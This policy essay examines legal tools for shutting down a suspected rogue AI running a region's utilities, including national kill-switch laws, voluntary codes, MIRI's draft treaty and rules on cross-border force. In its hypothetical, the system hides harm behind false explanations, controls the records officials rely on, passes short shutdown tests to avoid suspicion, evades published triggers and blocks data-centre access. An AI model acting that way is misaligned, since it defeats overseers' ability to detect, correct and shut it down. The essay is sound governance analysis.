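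In China, regulators can order a generative AI provider to suspend its service if they find a serious breach of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. These restrictions might contain the regional system, but they would probably also stop residents' payments.

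Even without a shutdown law, the American government has already restricted AI models. In June 2026 it ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act say the Commerce Department relied on export controls. These can keep a model from foreign users, but they wouldn't stop one that serves four million Americans.

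Other American emergency powers fit the regional case poorly:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communications facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one.
- The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary give emergency orders to protect the grid from a malicious electronic act, once the President has declared a grid security emergency. A few short power reductions in one district, on a grid that otherwise works well, would probably not count.

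The regional authority may not need any of these powers. It installed the system, and a customer can normally stop using a product, subject to its contract and its duty to keep the water running. A suspension would probably begin with an instruction from the authority's own management.

### Objections to a shutdown power

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Act would require each developer to build shutdown controls and carry out the order, without giving the government a universal button or direct access to companies' servers. This is clearly possible for a model on the developer's own machines, since OpenAI stopped its test runs in July. It is much harder once copies are running elsewhere, which California's own experts concede, according to Al Bayan. Some opponents say there is nothing to switch off. Critics of California's SB 1047, including OpenAI,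 Meta, Google and Hugging Face, complained of "technically infeasible requirements", according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

Businesses also worry about losing a service they rely on, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this, because the Secretary could slow a system or disable one capability before stopping it altogether, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders. When issuing one, the Secretary must therefore consider H in the earlier formula,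 the harm the system might do, but could overlook K, the deaths from the shutdown.

A wrongful shutdown would hurt people who cannot appeal under the bill. Only the company can petition the Secretary or use the bill's route to court. A hospital that lost its supply system could do neither, and the bill offers it no compensation. The company might not challenge the shutdown on the hospital's behalf if it had other customers and wanted good relations with the government.

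Political abuse is a more serious danger. The President can fire the Secretary at will, and nearly every complex AI system does something its developer didn't intend. An administration could use a minor fault to punish a company it disliked, or ignore a grave one at a company that supported it. The Secretary must consult other officials, but they have no veto. The bill would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. It would require a report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline for the report.

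In remarks republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Moran argues that AI should keep advancing and that good stewardship means people keep the ability to control it. This argument supports a shutdown power, but not giving it to one politician. Lieu's case that the government needs a clear authority and process is stronger, because officials without one will improvise. Hendrix saw the June directive as further evidence that the regulatory system needs to be more stable. A statute that defines when officials may order a shutdown and provides a right of appeal would limit their power as well as grant it.

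As a further limit, legislators could require a judge to approve a shutdown order within a day or two of its taking effect. They could also give the power to issue orders to a body with some independence from the government. A proposed California ballot initiative, as described by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would have a commission issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

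### Applying the law to the regional case

If the region is in the United States and the Kill Switch Act has passed, the Act probably covers a large AI company that runs the system for the authority. If the authority instead downloaded a model and runs it on its own servers, the Act may cover nobody, because the authority doesn't sell access to the model and the developer can't stop a copy it doesn't hold.

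Three of the four explanations for the rising deaths would count as covered incidents if at least 10 people had died. A hidden fault would be unintended conduct that killed people. A poor stand-in goal and deliberate harm with false explanations would both count as loss of control. The Secretary would only have to establish that the system's innocent explanation was false, not which of the other three was true. But officials can't prove even that while the system produces most of the records.

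Under the bill, the authority could instead order the system to shut down for an hour in one part of the district, with crews standing by to run the services by hand. If the system interfered with that order, the interference would itself be a covered incident, whatever had caused the deaths. People at the pumps could see whether the system had shut down without consulting its records. But a rogue system might obey a short test to avoid suspicion, and it could infer from the test that a longer shutdown was coming.

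The law depends on the company being able to carry out the order. A $20 million fine may frighten the company's directors, but it has no effect on a system they no longer control. If the regional system controls the doors and power supply of its own data centre, the company's shutdown command might not work. The bill lets federal officials inspect the site afterwards to check compliance, but it doesn't authorise them to cut the cables themselves. A law for this case would have to let crews enter the building and oblige power companies and cloud providers to help them. The British emergency regulations could do this. California's experts want developers to plan containment with their cloud providers, which would help if the developer lost access.

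The law also assumes that the officials are independent of the system. A Secretary in Washington probably is, but would depend on regional officials for much of the evidence. Those officials' messages, salaries and case files may pass through the system, and reporting the problem would mean admitting that they installed something dangerous. The company's confirmation that it had obeyed would also be unreliable if it came from records the system had written. If the national government used the same system, the Secretary might read a summary of the case that the system had written. Judges who used it for legal research would have a similar problem.

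Drafters could reduce this dependence by giving the decision to officials and a court outside the region, and by requiring some evidence from sources the system can't alter. Paper orders delivered by hand would reach the crews even if the system controlled the network. An order should lapse after a fixed period unless the court renews it, so that a mistaken shutdown doesn't continue indefinitely. When an order lapses, the region should return only to limited operation under human control. Otherwise, a system that could delay the court would regain all its powers automatically.

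The authority could secure much of this without new legislation. Before it connected the first pump, it could write into the contract a right to enter the data centre, a duty to keep manual controls working, and a clause that lets it suspend the system on suspicion without paying damages. Vendors would be much more willing to accept these terms before the sale than after four million people depended on their product.

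## Codes and treaties that call for termination

A national shutdown law does little against copies of a system that run abroad, and nothing if the government prefers to leave the system on. A treaty could address both problems by requiring every government to act, but no such treaty exists. The best-known text that sets out a general duty to terminate an AI system is a non-binding civil-society code from 2018.

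| Text | What it would have people do | Who has accepted it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Terminate a system once human control is no longer possible | No government or company is bound | Proposed principles |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its own limits | AI companies that signed | Voluntary |
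| EU code of practice (2025) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable | AI companies that signed | Voluntary, but linked to binding EU law |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 16 | Consider banning certain uses of AI | States that ratify it | Binding |
| White House accord (2026) | Set up internal controls and outside audits | Six American companies | Voluntary |
| US-China incident channel (2026) | Warn the other country of a serious incident | The two governments | Political agreement |
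| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Halt illegal training, power off suspect hardware, permit attacks on it | Nobody | Proposal |

### The termination obligation

The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, launched the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of 12 principles, in Brussels in 2018. Under the last principle, an institution that has set up an AI system has an "affirmative obligation" to terminate it if human control is no longer possible. "Institution" covers the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI, so in the regional case the duty would fall on both the authority and its supplier. The coalition wanted governments to write the principles into national law and international agreements.

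The duty to terminate begins oddly late. A September 2018 draft, published by the privacy group EPIC, required an institution to terminate a system if it "will lose control" of it, so the institution would have had to act on a forecast. The final version applies only after the institution has lost control, when it may have no way to terminate anything. But an authority that can still cut the power could argue that it has enough control that the duty does not apply.

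"Control" makes more sense as control over what the system does. The regional authority would then have to act if it ordered the system to restore full supply to the district and the system kept cutting supply, even though crews could still shut the system down. But the authority would have to show that the system was disobeying, which would be hard because the system would have an explanation for every cut.

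The guidelines set no standard of proof and make no allowance for people whom a shutdown would kill. They also require termination where suspension might be enough. Taken literally, they would make the authority erase a system even if that killed 40,000 people and had only a one-in-three chance of working. The suspicion threshold rules out such a shutdown even for officials who are certain the system is rogue. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice calls the obligation the "ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". The obligation probably works better as a warning to anyone about to install a system they couldn't remove. The memorandum also advises against proceeding with a project if an assessment reveals substantial risks, and that advice would have helped the region more than a duty to terminate.

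### Promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that point. A company that kept this promise would presumably stop running a model it considered rogue, but each company chooses its own limits.

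The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. If they find a model's risks unacceptable, they must fix this before going further, if necessary by withdrawing or recalling the model. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks anyway, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission would probably contact a signatory that ignored its own finding, and it can request a recall under Article 93. Even then, taking a model off the market doesn't switch off a copy that a customer already runs.

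The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to Associated Press coverage that month, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might notice that a company had lost control of a model, but none of these measures obliges the company to shut the model down, and no court could enforce the accord.

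Some experts still prefer voluntary measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on a survey of 24 American specialists who rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over several rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least. They were judging feasibility as well as merit, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They answered in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in, so their views may have changed. The survey was also about giving developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe, and a company asked to shut down its most profitable product during one has a much stronger reason to break a promise.

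### Promises between governments

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires each state that joins to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has met this requirement. The article covers kinds of use, such as letting AI ration electricity, and has no procedure for dealing with a single system that has gone wrong. Residents of the district could still use it to ask their government whether it had ever made the assessment.

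The United States and China have so far agreed only to warn each other. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), both governments showed interest in an emergency channel at a meeting in California in 2023. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought China saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two sides did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The channel came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

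In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI warnings. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except that the American one uses "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. As of 17 November, nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

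Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulation, but at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

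Both governments still have to decide what counts as a serious incident. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, or an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, noted that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report such incidents. Unexplained deaths in one district of one country might never qualify. If the regional system had copies in the other country, officials could use the channel to ask for help finding them, but the other country could refuse. Third countries have no such channel, including Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

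### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes a milder treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause a project with unacceptable risks.

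MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It wasn't written for removing a system already in service, though parts of it come close to covering that. Under Article II, if a developer trains AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission, the parties assume the developer is trying to build superintelligence unless the developer proves otherwise.

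Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which can act only when its members agree. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions.

Article IV contains the clearest duty to stop. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. A government that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. That body can also order a pause in a permitted run if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. The regional system has finished its training, so none of these rules would apply to it unless somebody was secretly retraining it.

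Article V requires any holding of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s to be moved to declared sites, where inspectors can monitor the chips and governments can disable them if necessary. Scher and colleagues think data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. That seems right for a centre that only trains models, but shutting down one that runs the region's pumps would probably cause a lot of damage.

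Article VII comes closer than anything else in these texts to a duty to act on suspicion. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. Nobody has to show that the hardware was doing prohibited work. The article has no exception for hardware that keeps a hospital supplied, so it shares a flaw with the Wingspread principle, which also made no allowance for the harm that a precaution can do. But the prohibited work is mostly large-scale training, and running existing models is allowed. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether an existing AI is doing something dangerous is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. A system that harmed a district using only its existing model could therefore pass every inspection.

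Under Article X, a host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in once the council calls for an inspection, and each country can receive at most 20 inspections a year. The council has to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each apparently block an inspection of their own sites. The article also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, which might matter more in the regional case, since a hospital buyer with a private list of late deliveries has evidence that a chip inspector wouldn't find.

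Under Article XI, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is modelled, allows ten days for an explanation. An explanation requested on the first day of the Hugging Face attack could still have arrived after the attack was over. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

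Article XII, on "protective actions", covers the use of force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, a member state may take necessary and proportionate action to prevent it. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Countries outside the agreement have made no such promise, and their legal position depends on the UN Charter.

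Article XII provides that states "may" attack, so none has to, even though the treaty was written by people who fear human extinction. Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which would do little to reassure four million people on the same grid as the target. The article probably wouldn't cover the regional system, since a system that runs one region badly is far from being able to destroy humanity.

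A country that leaves the agreement remains a legitimate target for attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best".

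### The case for fixing the rule in advance

Chatham House nevertheless wants governments to draft the documents now, because decision-makers in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. Its example is an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft existed years before governments were politically ready to accept it, and once they agreed, they adopted it fairly quickly in 2016. A prepared shutdown rule could save time in the same way, though the amendment dealt with gases whose effects governments could measure.

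A rule would also help governments that have to act together. Suppose the system has copies in three countries, and each government decides independently, with an 80% chance of ordering a shutdown. All three would order one only 51% of the time. Each might also hesitate because a shutdown would kill people at home and achieve nothing if a copy survived in another country. A rule binding all three to act on the same trigger would mostly remove that reason to hesitate.

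A rule that gives officials no choice about shutting a system down can also deter threats, because the system gains nothing by telling them that hospitals will suffer. This works only if officials would really obey the rule. Suppose they are certain that the system is rogue, a shutdown has an even chance of working, and a failed attempt would cause a million deaths on top of the usual 400,000. Obeying the rule would then lead to about 300,000 more deaths on average than leaving the system alone. Very few governments would obey, and a capable system could work that out.

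Deterrence is more likely to work on people than on an AI. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they think clear consequences will discourage governments from starting a forbidden project. A company might likewise maintain its manual controls better if it knew it would lose the product after losing control of it.

### The case against

A rule that leaves officials no discretion gives them no chance to notice that an alarm is false. After two independent alarms, there is still a 76% chance that the regional system is not rogue. Governments may also disagree about the facts. Chatham House recalls that rival accounts of where COVID-19 came from caused political division and fed conspiracy theories, and governments would have at least as much reason to dispute whether a rival's AI had gone rogue. A duty to terminate might also make officials less honest. If reporting a second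 alarm meant an immediate shutdown, a regional official who feared 4,000 deaths could easily decide that the second test had been faulty.

Rules also become outdated. MIRI's training limits are based on what models could do in mid-2025, and developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of computing. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately, for 30 days. This keeps the rule useful but brings back some of the discretion it was supposed to remove.

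A system can also learn from a published trigger what to avoid. In the earlier example of 100,000 systems, 100 of them rogue, suppose the rogue ones have learned to cut each test's chance of catching them from 90% to 10%. Requiring two alarms would then flag about one rogue system and 250 harmless ones, so officials who followed the rule would almost always be shutting down harmless systems. Keeping the trigger secret might help, but it would make the treaty hard to comply with.

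### Three designs for the regional case

The rule could take several forms once two independent tests have raised alarms:

- With an automatic duty, the authority must shut the system down.
- With a panel, outside experts examine the facts, and the authority must shut the system down if they confirm them.
- With permission, the authority may shut the system down but doesn't have to. MIRI's Article XII works this way.

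The table gives the expected number of deaths, using the earlier figures. It assumes that a shutdown works four times in five, that the panel wrongly clears one rogue system in ten and wrongly condemns one innocent system in five, and that officials who have permission to act do so half the time, regardless of the evidence.

| Situation after two alarms | Automatic duty | Duty with a panel | Permission |
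|---|---|---|---|
| A shutdown kills 4,000 | 33,400 | 37,700 | 65,700 |
| A shutdown kills 40,000 | 69,400 | 51,100 | 83,700 |
| A shutdown kills 4,000, and rogue systems have learned to evade the tests | 4,500 | 1,400 | 3,000 |

When a shutdown kills 4,000 people, the panel does slightly worse than the automatic duty, even though it adds information. This is because a system the panel has cleared still has about a 4% chance of being rogue, which is above the 1.4% threshold for shutting it down. If a shutdown kills 40,000, the threshold is about 14%, so the panel's clearance is enough to justify leaving the system running. Officials who think a shutdown must save five people for each one it kills would prefer the panel in both cases.

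The numbers in the last row are low because nearly all the systems that set off alarms there are not rogue. Leaving them all running would lead to about 1,600 deaths, so the automatic duty is much worse than doing nothing. The panel does better than both, but only if it relies on evidence the system can't alter.

Permission does badly in the first two rows because officials fail to act half the time, and each failure leads to about 65,000 expected deaths when a shutdown would kill 4,000. Real officials wouldn't decide at random, and good ones might better judge when to act. But they would also be strongly tempted to wait, knowing that everyone could count the people a shutdown had killed but nobody could identify the people it had saved.

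The table doesn't account for the time the panel needs to deliberate. If the system used that time to prepare, and the chance of a successful shutdown fell from 80% to about 66%, the panel would lose its whole advantage in the second row. One partial solution is Chatham House's recommendation of emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, within limits set by the courts. Its examples are fairly mild, such as demanding data and imposing temporary restrictions. In the regional case, two alarms could automatically bring in inspectors and require a human to approve every cut in supply, while the panel considered whether to shut the system down.

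The drafters would also have to decide what happens if the panel can't agree. Under MIRI's draft, the council does nothing when its members disagree. For a system with a 24% chance of being rogue, doing nothing is the wrong default if crews can restore services quickly and a shutdown would kill 4,000 people, but the right one if a shutdown would kill 40,000 and work only half the time, because the threshold for shutting down is then 40%. The authority could settle the default by running its drills before the panel meets.

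## Using force across a border

Officials may have a good rule for stopping a system but be unable to reach the machines. Suppose the four million people in the regional case live in one country, the home state, and the computers that run their services are in a data centre in another, the host state. The host state refuses to act. A third country, the outside state, suspects that the system is killing people and wants to stop it.

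Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen give three exceptions: consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. Countermeasures and necessity can excuse some other breaches of international law, but they can't justify an armed attack.

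| Ground | Main test | Can suspicion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The state concerned freely agrees | Yes, at any level |
| Security Council | The Council finds a threat to the peace and authorises action | Yes, if enough members agree |
| Self-defence | An armed attack has begun or is imminent | Very unlikely |
| Countermeasures | The target state has broken an international obligation | Only if the suspicion proves correct |
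| Necessity | The act is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Rarely, because evidence must establish the peril |

Bombing the data centre would be a use of force, and hacking it might be too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) explains that a cyber operation can count as force if it physically harms people or property, for instance by crashing aircraft. A growing number of states would also count operations that disable networks or delete data, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. If the outside state hacked the data centre and the region's pumps stopped, people would die in the home state, so the outside state would probably need a legal ground for using force against both countries.

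Milder sabotage may not violate the ban on force but still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another on matters the other has the right to decide. Corn and Jensen think a carefully designed operation that corrupted a rival's AI training data might break neither rule. But a region's water supply is a matter for the home state to decide. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* adds that autonomous cyber tools with effects abroad may violate sovereignty, and that the thresholds are uncertain. A state that released one of the "hunter/killer" AIs Vermeer considered would face the same uncertainty.

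### Who can consent

The host state can let foreign engineers into the data centre for any reason it likes, so nobody has to prove anything. But the engineers may do only what the host has agreed to. If the host agrees to suspending the system, they may not erase it.

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't hold office, or agree or refuse on behalf of a state. But it might run the host government's correspondence, payroll and police rosters, and the president might sign whatever it drafts. Lawyers normally ask who holds office and whether that government controls the territory. By both tests the president still speaks for the state, so her refusal to allow foreign force probably counts even if the system wrote it.

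Governments have sometimes accepted an invitation to intervene from a leader who did not control the country. In January 2017 West African troops entered the Gambia at the request of Adama Barrow, who had won the election but had to take his oath in Senegal because his predecessor wouldn't leave. Most governments already recognised Barrow. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it cited the approval of Guillermo Endara, the apparent winner of an annulled election, but the UN General Assembly still condemned the invasion. An outside state that declared a junior minister the real government because he favoured a shutdown would be in a position much closer to that of the United States in Panama.

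Consent obtained by coercion is invalid, but no rule turns a coerced refusal into consent. If the system threatens the host state's hospitals and the president therefore refuses to let the engineers in, the outside state still has no permission. Its envoys should at least ask her in person, away from any device the system controls, because a letter could be forged.

States could also consent in advance by treaty. The protective actions in MIRI's draft agreement would partly rest on this among its members.

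### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise measures once it determines there is a threat to the peace. This takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The threat needn't come from an army, since in 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Charter also sets no standard of proof, so the Council could presumably say the same of an AI system it considered 24% likely to be rogue.

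The UN Security Council could also choose a much milder measure than bombing. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order states to interrupt communications, which could cover the data links between the host and the region. The resolution could require crews to be ready at the pumps before anyone cut the links.

The United States and China have most of the world's leading AI companies, and both have a veto on the UN Security Council. If either one hosted the data centre or had sold the system to the region, it could block any resolution authorizing force.

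### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Other states may help, but the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the victim must first declare that it has been attacked and ask for help. An outside state therefore needs a request from the home state, unless the system has also harmed the outside state's own people. The court also reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A series of short power reductions would be an unusual form of armed attack, but it might cause enough deaths to qualify.

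The International Court of Justice's treatment of evidence would also make it hard to justify force on suspicion. In 1988 the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships. The court later found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence. The evidence against the regional system is weaker, because after two independent alarms it is still three times as likely to be innocent as rogue.

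If the worst harm hasn't happened yet, the usual test for using force comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also could not be unreasonable or excessive.

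The ordinary version of the regional case fails this test. Deaths have been rising for months, and officials have had time to commission statistical tests. They also have a choice of means, because the home state can cut the data links on its own side of the border without anyone's permission. Crews would have to take over the pumps, as they would after a bombing, but nobody would have attacked the host. The answer changes if the system announces that it will shut off a neighbouring country's hospitals tonight and the home state can't cut the links in time.

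The *Caroline* test mainly concerns timing, and a threat can be immediate without being likely. If officials think there is a one-in-four chance that the system is about to strike at midnight, they can't determine from Webster's wording whether that chance is high enough to justify force.

*Predictive defense systems and pre emptive strikes under international law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, describes pre-emptive force against an imminent threat as accepted and preventive force against a threat that may develop later as unlawful. But some states reject even pre-emptive force, because Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an attack that "occurs". There is much wider agreement that preventive force is unlawful. In 1981, for example, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that wasn't yet running.

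Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, take the minority view that AI systems with physical bodies should be allowed to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that aren't imminent. They call this position highly provocative. The rule would suit this case badly, since the outside state might attack one suspected AI on the judgment of another.

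Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, a version of MIRI's proposal, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter to support pre-emptive action against superintelligence. But under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. The treaty's members could agree to accept such attacks on themselves, but they couldn't widen the right to attack non-members.

### Whose attack is it?

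A state normally invokes self-defence in response to an attack by another state. Since an AI has no legal personality, lawyers have to attribute its actions to a state or treat it somewhat like an armed group.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and its regional governments, even when they exceed their authority. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for a person or group acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian aid, applies this rule to the AI-enabled weapons that Iran has supplied to Hamas. Supplying the weapons isn't enough to make Iran responsible for how Hamas uses them, because Article 8 depends on control.

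Article 8 fits a rogue AI badly because it covers persons and groups of persons, and a rogue AI by definition acts outside human control. The less control the host retains over the system, the weaker the case that the host is attacking anyone.

Deployment might be a better basis for attribution. A post on Verfassungsblog (2024) describes a dispute over state responsibility when fully autonomous systems go beyond their mandate. The legal scholar Berenice Boutin would not hold the state responsible where the causal link has become too tenuous, while Paola Gaeta would, because a state actor deployed the system. The post rejects causality as a basis for attribution. On Gaeta's view, the home state would be responsible in the regional case because its regional authority installed the system. The home state would then be harming its own people, which may be a grave wrong but isn't an attack by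 one country on another.

Buchan asks whether a state can breach the ban on force through harm it never intended, and one of his examples is a drone that kills a civilian because its facial recognition fails. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens an existing trend away from requiring subjective fault, since people can't always trace a learning system's actions to a human intention. This trend would make it easier to hold a state responsible for harm done by an AI it had deployed, but it wouldn't make the host responsible for a system that somebody else runs on rented machines.

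The remaining option is to treat the AI like a non-state armed group. The United States and several allies claim a right to use force against such a group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. In September 2014, for example, the United States told the UN that it could strike the Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government couldn't or wouldn't prevent attacks from its territory. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to this doctrine. The International Court of Justice hasn't endorsed it, and in a 2004 opinion the court described self-defence as a response to an attack by a state.

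Even supporters of the doctrine would normally expect the outside state to ask the host to act first. A host with working police can send them into a data centre, so it is rarely unable to act. It may be unwilling only because it thinks a 24% suspicion is too weak to justify cutting off four million people, which is a defensible judgment. The doctrine would support intervention more strongly if the AI had taken over the police's communications, or if the host had strong evidence and sheltered the system anyway.

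### Countermeasures and necessity

Countermeasures let a state break an obligation to another state that has wronged it, in order to make that state comply with the law. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they can't involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance first. A brief cyber operation that suspended the model and kept it intact would meet these conditions better than one that erased it, as long as the pumps kept running.

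A state may take countermeasures only if the host has done something wrong. States have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm foreign countries, as the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. A host that received good evidence about the system and ignored it might breach this duty. But if the state taking countermeasures has misjudged the facts, it becomes the wrongdoer. At a suspicion of 24%, that is the more likely outcome. The law is also unsettled on whether a country that hasn't been injured may take countermeasures on behalf of one that has.

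Necessity looks more promising because it doesn't require a wrongdoer. Article 25 of the Commission's articles allows a state to breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned, and a state that contributed to the situation can't use the defence.

The classic example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Nobody protested, but the wreck was outside Britain's territorial waters and its crew had left, so the case is a poor precedent for bombing a data centre in another country.

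Hungary pleaded necessity in the 1990s to justify abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, which it feared would damage the environment and drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected the defence. It held that a peril can be imminent even if it is far off, but that the state must show the peril is certain and inevitable, not merely possible. The Commission's commentary is a little more lenient, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

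Two alarms and a list of late deliveries probably don't do that. Another problem for the home state is that it helped create the danger by installing the system. The outside state didn't, but it would still have to explain why the home state couldn't cut its own cables. Necessity is therefore most useful for small breaches, such as blocking the system's traffic despite a telecommunications treaty. It can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression, under Article 26.

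### Protecting people from their own government

All of these grounds seem to leave out the people in the district. At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders accepted that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council if a government is "manifestly failing" to do so and peaceful means are inadequate.

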